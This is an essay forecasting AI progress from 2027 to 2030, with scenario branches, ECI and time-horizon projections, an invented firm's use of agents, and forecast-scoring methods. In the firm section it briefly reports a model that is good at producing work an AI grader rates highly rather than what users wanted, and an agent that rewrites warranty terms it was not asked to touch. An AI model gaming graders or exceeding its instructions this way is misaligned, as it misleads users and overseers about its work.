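Four of the five methods are simple extrapolations that leave out most or all of the further speed-up from the loop, so their dates could be too late. But the fifth relies on staff reports, which may be too optimistic. The methods also aren't independent, because they draw heavily on the same recent burst of progress, much of it at Anthropic. If that burst had a cause that won't recur, most of the dates would move later.

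The full model instead simulates many possible futures, each with its own settings for things such as how quickly research taste improves. The forecasters kept only the runs that showed an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the runs that met both conditions had been speeding up less steeply.

Lifland and colleagues admit that their model hadn't predicted anything like this. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave a less than 4% chance that progress would be running at 1.7 or more by November. The filter therefore keeps fewer than four in 100 of that version's runs, all with unusual settings, and those runs may match November for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach a strong conclusion, and they warned that they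 had published quickly and might have made errors.

A surprise that large could mean that AI research is accelerating much faster than the model allowed, or that 1.7 is too high. The filtered model assumes the 1.7, so it can't help a forecaster decide which is true.

thezvi had already expected something similar from the companies' own statements, and argues that anyone who changed their forecast a lot had been underestimating the evidence. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

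### Reasons to expect a weaker loop

After METR's report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's forum page, offered a simpler explanation of Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

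This explanation fits the public data well, and METR partly agrees with it about late 2025. It fits less well with 2026, when METR thinks AI's contribution grew. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist couldn't see. If Anthropic was catching up, its scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate through 2027, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up the research, the line should get steeper in 2027, and OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time.

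OpenAI's scores show little sign so far that AI is speeding up its progress. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while Epoch's figure for the industry since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, and the two indexes may not match exactly. An average that starts in August 2025 could also miss a more recent speedup, which is possible because OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents elevenfold between May and October 2026.

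In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. This suggests faster progress, but Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Even if the improvement is real, the graph doesn't show how much of it came from AI.

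A one-time jump from a larger model can also look like a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. This fits the points quite well. If AI caused 80% of the extra growth, its contribution would be a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.7. The chart has so few points that several explanations could fit it.

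Growing inputs could explain some of the rest. Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026. If a is 0.5, 2.7 times as many researchers would raise research output by a factor of 1.6 without any help from AI. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so its earlier rate of progress already includes some of this effect, and only faster hiring would explain an acceleration. Computing power for experiments may matter more. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August as agent use and the supply of computing power grew.

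People still come up with most of the important ideas, at least at OpenAI. Infobae reports that the company's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every key idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had spotted key insights. Another had the main idea but couldn't get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas for both models.

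This counts against an SAR in early 2027, because much of such a system's work would be choosing what to try. It is weaker evidence about 2028, because in the couple of months between the two models, some pretraining researchers went from saying Codex had contributed no key ideas to saying it had contributed a few. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

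OpenAI's schedule is also later than the AI Futures forecast. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the system it describes would work under human supervision, which sounds less demanding than an SAR. Company targets are often optimistic, though OpenAI says it met its previous target of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks are still well below half, which also suggests a later date, as does Naam's finding of short horizons on real work.

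### Three settings for a forecast

A forecaster can represent the loop with one of three settings. The accelerations in the table are judgements, and each ECI gain is the acceleration multiplied by 14 points a year.

| Setting | AI-attributable acceleration in late 2026 | Gain in the top ECI score in 2027 | After 2027 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.1 | 15 points | Little further speed-up, because computing power and human judgement limit research | OpenAI's index and its staff survey |
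| Moderate | 1.3 | 18 points | Progress speeds up gradually, but only while developers keep adding chips (a × m is less than b) | METR's 1.4 for all developers, adjusted for AI's share |
| Strong | 1.7 | 24 points or more | The loop sustains itself (a × m is greater than b) | METR's main estimate for Anthropic; the AI Futures forecast |

Forecasters should apply the multiplier only once. Recent growth already includes whatever help AI has given, so multiplying the latest rate by 1.7 would count that help twice. Even the 14 points a year may include a little of that help, because Epoch's trend runs into 2026.

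The moderate setting is the best central choice for now because the top ECI score has recently grown by about 18 points a year, which is what a multiplier of 1.3 would produce. The strong setting applies Anthropic's rate to the whole frontier. That would be reasonable if Anthropic stays in front or its rivals speed up similarly, but neither had clearly happened by November 2026.

The strong setting should still have its own branch, with a substantial probability, because METR's staff saw evidence that others outside Anthropic can't evaluate. An SAR by the end of 2027 should get a probability below 50%. It would require an acceleration near the top of the plausible range to continue for another year, and AI to take over choosing research ideas, which it had barely begun to do at OpenAI.

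ECI scores for 2027 will test the strong setting much better than the weak and moderate ones. The scores predicted under the weak and moderate settings differ by only three points at the end of the year, about the index's margin of error, while the strong setting's score would be at least six points higher than both.

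## A worked forecast for 2027 to 2030

This forecast has four branches. Its weights, probabilities and ranges are illustrative judgements, and another forecaster could use the same structure with different numbers.

### The four branches

Three of the branches depend on how fast the top ECI score rises, on average, between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. A deliberate or imposed slowdown overrides them, so exactly one branch will apply.

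| Branch | Rule | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Less than 10 ECI points a year | 0.20 |
| The trend holds and deployment lags (the middle branch) | 10 to 20 points a year | 0.40 |
| AI research feedback takes hold | More than 20 points a year | 0.25 |
| Deliberate or imposed slowdown | Before 2029, the leading developers stop training their strongest models for at least three months, by agreement or on government orders | 0.15 |

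At five ECI points per doubling, a gain of 10 points a year corresponds to a test horizon that doubles every six months, and 20 points a year to one that doubles every three months. METR's estimates from January 2026 fall into all three bands, depending on the period measured. The 50% horizon doubled every 197 days (6.5 months) since 2019, every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023 and every 89 days (2.9 months) since 2024. The choice between the first three branches therefore depends partly on which period is the best guide.

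The rule doesn't account for why progress is fast, so the feedback branch applies even if the top score rises 24 points a year only because developers train much larger models. This is a weakness, but outsiders can check a score, and they can't check its cause while Anthropic redacts most of the evidence. The rule also leaves out deployment, so the lag predicted in the middle branch could turn out wrong even if the ECI stays on trend.

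A weight of 0.15 for the slowdown branch implies a chance of about 8% in each of 2027 and 2028.

### The assumption register

The middle branch depends on ten assumptions, and each of the other branches drops at least one. For most of the evidence, the table only names the source, but two recent METR experiments need more explanation.

One is METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure uplift over working without AI, and a script's running time is unusually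 easy to check. But the pilot is better evidence than a staff survey that newer models speed up this kind of research.

METR has also tested when agents stop being better value than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. METR ran six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model the fastest. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. The agents were better value only up to budgets of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. Volunteers had already found the easy gains, and the models were older than those of November 2026, so the result probably understates what newer agents can do. Even so, agents that are cheaper for small improvements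 may not be for large ones.

| Assumption | Evidence | Branch that drops it | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test horizons double every three to six months | METR's 131 days since 2023 | Progress slows | The top ECI score rises by less than 10 points in 2027 |
| 2. Each doubling is about as hard as the last | Fithian, for tasks above 30 minutes | Feedback | METR measures three doublings in a row, each clearly quicker than the one before |
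| 3. Horizons on real research tasks double about every six months | OpenAI's success rates; Naam | Feedback | OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks passes 68% by October 2027 |
| 4. Training compute grows at least 2.6-fold a year | Epoch AI on chips and power; Fitzgerald on spending | Progress slows | The four big technology companies plan to spend less in 2028 than in 2027 |
| 5. AI makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast | METR's figure for all developers | Feedback | The top ECI score rises by more than 20 points in 2027 |
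| 6. People choose most research directions until the end of 2028 | Infobae; Newsroom America | Feedback | A leading developer credits AI with most of the key ideas behind a new model |
| 7. No long joint or compulsory halt to training | The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks | Slowdown | Developers or a government announce a halt of three months or more |
| 8. Agents become good value on larger jobs | The Decoder; Gundlach and colleagues on prices | Progress slows | The best expenditure horizon on the speedrun is still about $3,300 at the end of 2027 |
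| 9. Most large firms need over a year to let an agent run alone | The Goldman Sachs survey | Feedback | McKinsey finds most large firms scaling agents in three or more functions by the end of 2027 |
| 10. AI company revenue at least doubles in 2027 | Epoch AI's revenue series | Progress slows | OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined run rate below $290 billion at the end of 2027 |

Assumption 2 is the least certain for long tasks. Fithian found that above 30 minutes, each doubling of task length adds about the same difficulty, but nobody knows whether this continues for jobs that take months, which METR's tasks don't cover.

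Sarma and colleagues suggest abandoning slower forecasts if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research. The middle branch already expects AI to complete two-week tasks on tests by the end of 2027, so the software trigger should specify ordinary projects, where the same result would be a surprise.

### Working out two rows

The 80% horizon on tests uses the same doubling formula as the earlier projections, H₀ × 2^(t/d). H₀ is nine hours in October 2026, Naam's ECI-based estimate for OpenAI. The time t is 14 months to December 2027, 26 months to December 2028 and 50 months to December 2030. For the middle branch, the doubling time d is 131 days, or 4.3 months, which gives:

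9 × 2^(14/4.3) ≈ 86 hours in December 2027

9 × 2^(26/4.3) ≈ 595 hours in December 2028

METR's 95% interval for that doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, or 3.5 to 5.3 months. This gives 56 to 144 hours for 2027 and 270 to 1,550 hours for 2028. For 2030, even the longest doubling time gives more than 6,000 hours, so the table lists only "over 2,000", which is about a year of one person's work. These doubling times come from the 50% horizon, and using them here assumes the 80% horizon grows equally fast.

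The other branches change only d or t.

- If progress slows, d is between 6.5 months, METR's long-run figure, and 12 months. The reinforcement-learning argument in *METR Time Horizons* supports the faster of these two rates better than the slower one.
- With feedback, d is 2.9 months at the slow end. At the fast end the first doubling takes 2.9 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.
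- With a slowdown, d stays at 4.3 months, but progress loses 0 to 12 months by the end of 2027, 4 to 18 months by the end of 2028 and 4 to 36 months by the end of 2030.

The row for real research tasks uses the same formula, with H₀ at 18 minutes, or 0.3 hours, and a doubling time of six months in the middle branch:

0.3 × 2^(14/6) ≈ 1.5 hours in December 2027

0.3 × 2^(26/6) ≈ 6 hours in December 2028

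0.3 × 2^(50/6) ≈ 97 hours in December 2030

The ends of the range use doubling times of four and eight months. The six-month doubling time is 1.4 times the doubling time on tests, and the other branches keep that ratio. If progress slows, real horizons double every 9 to 17 months. With feedback, they double every four months or faster. The slowdown branch keeps the six-month doubling time and loses the same months as before.

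The starting value could also be as low as 5 minutes or as high as 54, which would divide or multiply the whole row by at least three. The table uses 18 minutes to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. The row would need to be wider to serve as an 80% range.

### The full table

Horizons are in hours and revenue is in billions of dollars a year.

| Measure | End of | Progress slows | Trend holds, deployment lags | Feedback | Slowdown |
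|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on tests | 2027 | 20–40 | 56–144 | 255–690 | 12–86 |
| | 2028 | 40–144 | 270–1,550 | Over 2,000 | 33–310 |
| | 2030 | 160–1,860 | Over 2,000 | Over 2,000 | 86 to over 2,000 |
| 80% horizon on real research tasks | 2027 | 0.5–0.9 | 1–3.4 | 3.4–5.1 | 0.4–1.5 |
| | 2028 | 0.9–2.2 | 3–27 | 27–300 | 0.8–3.8 |
| | 2030 | 2.3–14 | 23–1,740 | Over 1,700 | 1.5–61 |
| US firms using AI | 2027 | 28–34% | 31–38% | 33–42% | 30–37% |
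| | 2028 | 31–41% | 36–50% | 42–58% | 35–48% |
| | 2030 | 35–50% | 45–65% | 55–80% | 42–62% |
| Kinds of work, out of five, where agents run without step-by-step review | 2027 | 1 | 1–2 | 2 | 1–2 |
| | 2028 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 1–3 |
| | 2030 | 1–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 2–4 |
| Combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | 2027 | 200–260 | 290–360 | 360–580 | 220–320 |
| | 2028 | 240–370 | 440–650 | 730–1,740 | 280–510 |
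| | 2030 | 270–570 | 680–1,470 | Over 1,500 | 370–1,150 |
| Employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | 2027 | 15–26% | 17–31% | 19–34% | 16–29% |
| | 2028 | 14–29% | 16–37% | 21–45% | 15–34% |
| | 2030 | 10–35% | 15–50% | 25–65% | 13–45% |

The figures for US firms refer to the Census question on AI use in any business function. The middle branch uses the logistic curves fitted to that series, with ceilings between 50% and 100%. Adoption keeps rising even if progress slows, because most firms haven't yet made much use of the models they can already buy. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) claims that the effects of existing AI would take more than a decade to work through institutions even if all progress stopped. It gives no calculation for the decade, but it seems right that the effects would continue after progress stopped.

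The five kinds of work are software, customer support, legal and financial documents, scientific research, and medicine. A kind of work counts if more than half of the large US firms that use AI for it let agents finish ordinary jobs without a person approving each step. Customer support will probably meet this test first and medicine last. The forecast excludes robotaxis because they already run without a driver in some cities.

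The revenue forecast starts from an estimated run rate of $145 billion at the end of 2026. The combined run rate grew by about 17% a month between January and August, when it reached $105 billion, and we assume half that growth rate for the rest of the year. In the middle branch, revenue then grows by a factor of 2 to 2.5 in 2027, 1.5 to 1.8 in 2028, and 1.25 to 1.5 in each year after that.

The revenue row is also a check on the investment plans. AI would have to earn $295 billion a year to pay for 60% of a $1 trillion investment. Revenue reaches that level by the end of 2027 in the middle branch, but not in the slow branch. In the slow branch, companies would probably cut their investment plans for 2028, which would slow progress further.

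The employment gap uses the ADP payroll measure. On its recent trend, it would reach about 26% at the end of 2027, 30% at the end of 2028 and 39% at the end of 2030. The ranges overlap heavily, so this row will be of little use in telling which branch is under way.

### Combining the branches

The table gives the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by the end of 2028 in each branch, with two sets of weights for combining them.

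| Branch | Chance of an SAR by the end of 2028 | Weight, first set | Weight, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Trend holds, deployment lags | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Feedback | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Slowdown | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

First set: 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.05 ≈ 27%

Second set: 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.05 ≈ 45%

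The chance in the feedback branch is below 1 because a fast-rising ECI doesn't guarantee good judgement about what to research.

The weights behind the 27% suit a reader who relies on evidence that outsiders can check. OpenAI's own index has risen at a rate well inside the middle branch, and Naam finds short horizons on real work. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models with the highest ECI scores were among those that failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so high scores evidently don't yet make a model a good researcher.

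The 45% weights suit a reader who trusts METR's judgement of evidence the public can't see. Its researchers saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. They weren't confident, because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in (thezvi quotes both findings). Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on checkable tasks, and much of AI research is checkable.

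Readers can fairly question how far to trust METR here. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the public report "is missing too much", and notes that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

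For a reader with only public evidence, 27% is the better starting point. If that reader comes to think the feedback branch is somewhat more likely, moving 0.10 of weight to it from the middle branch adds 6.5 percentage points.

Some informed people would go well above 45%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if there were nothing close to one by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows AI down. Raising the feedback weight to 0.70, with 0.05 for slower progress and 0.10 for the middle branch, would give 58%.

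The choice of weights matters less for deployment. Suppose the chance that more than half of US firms use AI by the end of 2030 is 10% if progress slows, 65% in the middle branch, 95% with feedback and 55% with a slowdown. The overall probability is then 60% with the first set of weights and 73% with the second. METR's redactions therefore matter less to someone planning for office software than to someone planning safety research.

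### An ordinary firm in December 2028

This account follows an invented firm with 300 employees that sells and installs commercial refrigerators in Ohio. Its agents perform at the level forecast in the middle branch. They can complete test tasks that take a person more than three months, but on the firm's own requests, they complete about four in five of the jobs that would take an experienced employee six hours.

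Agents answer most customer questions about deliveries, book routine repairs and refund up to $200. The support manager no longer approves their replies, but she reads every complaint and 50 random conversations a week. In accounts, an agent matches invoices to orders overnight, and a clerk sorts out the ones that don't match before releasing any payments.

The three programmers write little code themselves. Agents change the online shop and run the tests, and a second model reviews the changes. A programmer still reads any change to payments or to the 20-year-old stock system, which the agents break more often than anything else.

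The work of preparing quotations has changed less. An agent reads a building's drawings and drafts a bid in ten minutes, and an estimator then spends an hour checking it because one wrong compressor could cost $40,000. Technicians do all of the installation.

Most of the remaining failures come from misunderstanding what somebody wanted. A customer asks for "the same as last time" after two different orders, and the agent picks the wrong one without asking. Another agent, told to tidy the product list, also rewrites the warranty terms. Early users of Astra 6.2 had similar trouble in 2026. thezvi also found that model very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Similarly, the refrigerator firm's reviewing model sometimes approves neat code that does the wrong thing.

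People rarely ask agents to make strategic decisions, such as whether to open a branch in Indiana. High-level planning was also rare among the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave to agents in 2026, according to Help Net Security.

Agents affect about 40% of office hours and do that work ten times as fast. Checking takes 20% of the time the work used to take, and staff redo a fifth of it from scratch. Office output per hour has therefore risen by a quarter:

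1 / (0.60 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08) = 1.25

The firm hasn't laid anyone off because of AI, but it hired one junior clerk this year instead of the usual three. It spends about $400 a month on agents for each office worker. The median researcher at OpenAI was already using $2,400 worth of agents a day, at list prices, in October 2026.

Most of the agents came built into accounting and support software the firm already had. Walmart had a similar experience on a much larger scale. Observer reports that Walmart's trial of selling through OpenAI's Instant Checkout did poorly, while about half the users of Walmart's own app had tried its built-in assistant.

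### Three common faults

Treating a capability date as a deployment date can make a forecast years too early. In the middle branch, test horizons reach about 595 hours in December 2028. At one doubling every six months, real horizons wouldn't reach that length until about April 2032, and firms would then need time to change how they work before they could hand over three-month projects. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* similarly argues that the Mythos preview's record probably won't persuade American companies to give up control. A forecast should give separate dates for capability, deployment and the transformation of society, which Sarma and colleagues treat as three stages for this reason.

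Stacking favourable assumptions is harder to notice, because each one can look reasonable. A simple model in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shows how much it matters. It assumes that coding uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder:

months = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift at which AI amounts to an automated coder, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were 2 for U₀, 20 for U₁ and five months for d, which put the automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028. An April survey of Anthropic staff put uplift at 4, and the same series of surveys suggests a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Using both figures brings the date forward a year, to May 2027. A METR study supports a starting uplift of 1.2, which moves the date to May 2029 if the doubling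 time stays at five months.

If the two favourable values were independent and each had a 25% chance of being right, the chance that both were right would be about 6%. But both come from surveys of the same staff. If those people overestimate how much AI helps them, both values could be wrong, so they don't count as two separate pieces of evidence for an early date. A forecaster can make the same mistake in the other direction by combining a chip shortage, a fall in revenue and a long pause, which can delay almost any milestone.

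Leaving out a branch changes the total even when the remaining numbers are sound. Lifland and colleagues state that their August forecasts assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their medians for an automated coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. These are legitimate conditional forecasts, but people who quote the dates without the condition leave out the slowdown branch. Leaving it out here, and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1, would raise the 27% to 31% and the 45% to 52%.

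With the first set of weights, dropping the feedback branch because it is frightening would cut the chance of an SAR from 27% to about 10%. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against settling on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. The middle branch has the largest weight, and dropping it because it makes a dull story would raise the chance to 35%.

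## Scoring and revising the forecast

The worked forecast put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) existing by the end of 2028 at 27% under one set of weights and 45% under the other. A forecaster can score both figures at the start of 2029, but one result isn't enough to tell which weights were better.

### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

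(p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if no SAR exists | Score if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 45% | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance is q, the average score for a forecast of p is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

This is lowest when p equals q. If the true chance of an SAR is 27%, a forecast of 45% scores about 0.03 (0.18²) worse on average than a forecast of 27%. When the question resolves, though, the 45% forecast will score 0.13 worse if the event didn't happen and 0.23 better if it did. Because single results vary this much, it would take about 100 independent questions of this kind before the average gap was twice its standard error.

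Published comparisons also involve tiny gaps. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test on 177 Metaculus questions in which a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). Before a statistical correction to its probabilities, the model had scored 0.0999. The crowd's probabilities didn't get the same correction, so the model's win may come entirely from it.

A forecast therefore needs dozens of questions, many of them due within a year, alongside the few that matter most. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls it unfortunate that Anthropic made no intermediate predictions before that date. It offers its own prediction that by early 2027 agents will succeed more often than not on tasks that take a skilled research engineer a full day. Anyone can compare that with OpenAI's success rates long before it is clear whether AGI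 has arrived. Redwood also warns that AI companies might not release their most powerful systems quickly, which would delay any public verdict, including one on an SAR.

The questions should cover different subjects. Ten questions about coding benchmarks might all depend on one model release and so provide little more evidence than one question. Forecasters should also be compared on the same questions. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise.

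### A yearly scorecard

The State of AI Report has graded its own predictions every year since 2019. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% if partial successes get half credit.

A prediction counts as partial if it was right about the direction but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or involved a different company. This rule makes compound predictions look better than they are. If a prediction has two independent conditions, each with a 70% chance, both will hold 49% of the time and exactly one will hold 42% of the time. With half credit for partial predictions, the expected score is 0.49 + 0.21, or 70%, the same as for a single condition. The rule now matters more because the editors graded five of the latest ten predictions as partial,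 compared with eight of the first 59.

The editors never change the original wording, and they print a reason for each verdict so that readers can dispute it. Independent judges would be even better. Metaculus sends disputes about its easier AGI question to a vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

Many of the predictions graded as misses came true later than forecast. In 2018 the editors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. On predictions up to 2024, counting half credit, the editors scored 75% for industry and 38% each for geopolitics and investment, though the last two had only four predictions each.

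The scorecard doesn't include probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from it. The editors say they prefer to predict unlikely events, and a 48% hit rate could be excellent for those. If they had attached a probability to each prediction, readers could check whether it was.

### Revising with Bayes' rule

A forecaster doesn't have to wait until 2029 to learn something about the branches. Bayes' rule multiplies each branch's weight by the likelihood of the new evidence in that branch, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

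new weight = old weight × likelihood / sum of these products over all branches

Suppose OpenAI's data show that its agents' 80% horizon on real research tasks has reached an hour by mid-2027. Starting from 18 minutes in October 2026, the horizon would reach only about 45 minutes by then under the middle branch's six-month doubling time, but at least 72 minutes under the feedback branch. The likelihoods in the table are judgements based on those figures.

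| Branch | Old weight | Likelihood of an hour by mid-2027 | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.05 |
| Trend holds, deployment lags | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 0.32 |
| Feedback | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.54 |
| Slowdown | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.37, which is the chance the forecaster gave this result in advance. If the chance of an SAR within each branch stays the same, the overall chance rises from 27% to about 49%.

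If the horizon doesn't reach an hour, the likelihoods become 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8, and the chance of an SAR falls to about 15%. The two possible revisions average out to the starting figure:

0.37 × 49% + 0.63 × 15% ≈ 27%

So a forecaster who expects the evidence to push the estimate up should raise it now.

It's best to write down the likelihoods before the result comes out, because afterwards almost any result can seem to fit a favourite branch. Another common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Naam's estimate of the real horizon uses OpenAI's own success rates. Treating them as two independent pieces of good news, each with the likelihoods above, would raise the chance of an SAR to 66% instead of 49%.

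### Signs to watch in 2027

The thresholds in the table come from the worked forecast and are for the end of 2027 unless the table gives another date.

| Sign | Publisher and frequency | Branch it favours | Does it depend on company disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ECI score | Epoch AI, as new results come in | Below 183: progress slows. 183 to 193: middle. Above 193: feedback | Not for released models |
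| Time horizon on tests | METR, irregularly | Three doublings in a row, each clearly quicker: feedback | Only for unreleased models |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour research tasks | OpenAI, no fixed schedule | By October, below 50%: progress slows. 50% to 68%: middle. Above 68%: feedback | Yes |
| Anthropic's speed of progress against its earlier pace | Anthropic, with some model releases; METR, once so far | Clearly above 1.9: feedback | Yes |
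| Combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Epoch AI, irregularly | Below $290 billion: progress slows. Above $360 billion: feedback | Partly; Anthropic has to publish accounts as a listed company |
| Planned investment for 2028 | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, with quarterly results | Below 2027 spending: progress slows | Yes |
| US firms using AI | Census Bureau, every two weeks | Below 31%: progress slows, weakly. Above 38%: feedback, weakly | No |
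| A joint or compulsory halt to training | Developers or governments, no schedule | Three months or more: slowdown | Yes, unless a government orders it |

The ECI score deserves the most attention because its growth defines three of the branches. The companies control most of the evidence about what causes that growth. Naam notes that OpenAI has released more detailed data on real work than Anthropic has. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has said it will give six METR employees access much like its own staff's, but the company still decides whether to grant this kind of access.

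thezvi reports an estimate of at least 1.5 for Anthropic's speed, from the document Anthropic published with Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic later estimated 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models, so the three figures are not clear evidence that the pace is quickening.

If a company stops publishing a data series, that may be evidence. It might be hiding a disappointing number to protect its share price, or a very high one to avoid regulation. The forecaster should estimate in advance how likely the company would be to stop publishing in each branch. If the likelihood is about the same in all four, the branch weights shouldn't change.

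A joint halt would probably have some warning signs. In early December, thezvi's *AI #197* covered a second essay by Amodei on pacing the frontier, with five things he wants in AI legislation. A bill with a start date, or a limit on perplexity signed by several companies, would be much stronger evidence than another essay.

### How two forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has often revised its dates and usually explained why. Its forecasters define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a harder milestone than the automated coder or the SAR, so the table lists the three separately. The dates up to January 2026 come mostly from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

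| Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2028 (April 2025), end of 2029 (August), December 2030 (January 2026), about mid-2029 (April) | 2031 (April 2025), 2033 (July), January 2035 (January 2026), about mid-2033 (April) |
| Automated coder | Late 2029 (January 2026), mid-2028 (April), November 2027 (August) | Early 2032 (January 2026), mid-2030 (April), January 2030 (August) |
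| SAR | End of 2028 (August 2026), 2027 (November) | About 2030 (before November 2026), 2027 (November) |

In July 2025, Lifland pushed back his AGI date because the group had corrected its model and because METR's trial had found that AI tools slowed programmers down. He moved it again in November after seeing early results from a new model. That month, Kokotajlo said events were running somewhat behind *AI 2027*. Several newspapers then exaggerated the delay by comparing the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with a new median.

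In spring 2026, the forecast dates started moving earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four reasons. They had switched to METR's new task set, added results from newer models, and cut their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. That last change lowered the requirement for the milestone, so it would have moved his date earlier even if the estimated trend had stayed the same.

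In August the group added methods based on uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that both agreed with the horizon method, but Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that favoured their existing views. The August dates also aren't strictly comparable with the April ones, because some forecasters had previously allowed for slowdowns and none did in August. The November move to 2027 came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic.

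The Metaculus crowd's median forecast also moved later and then earlier. This table shows those medians, and the February 2025 row comes from the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI (the easier question) | First general AI system (the harder one) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
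| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The harder date moved forward by more than two years between June and October 2026, before METR's report came out. The middle half of Metaculus forecasts still ran from March 2028 to October 2036, so forecasters were very unsure.

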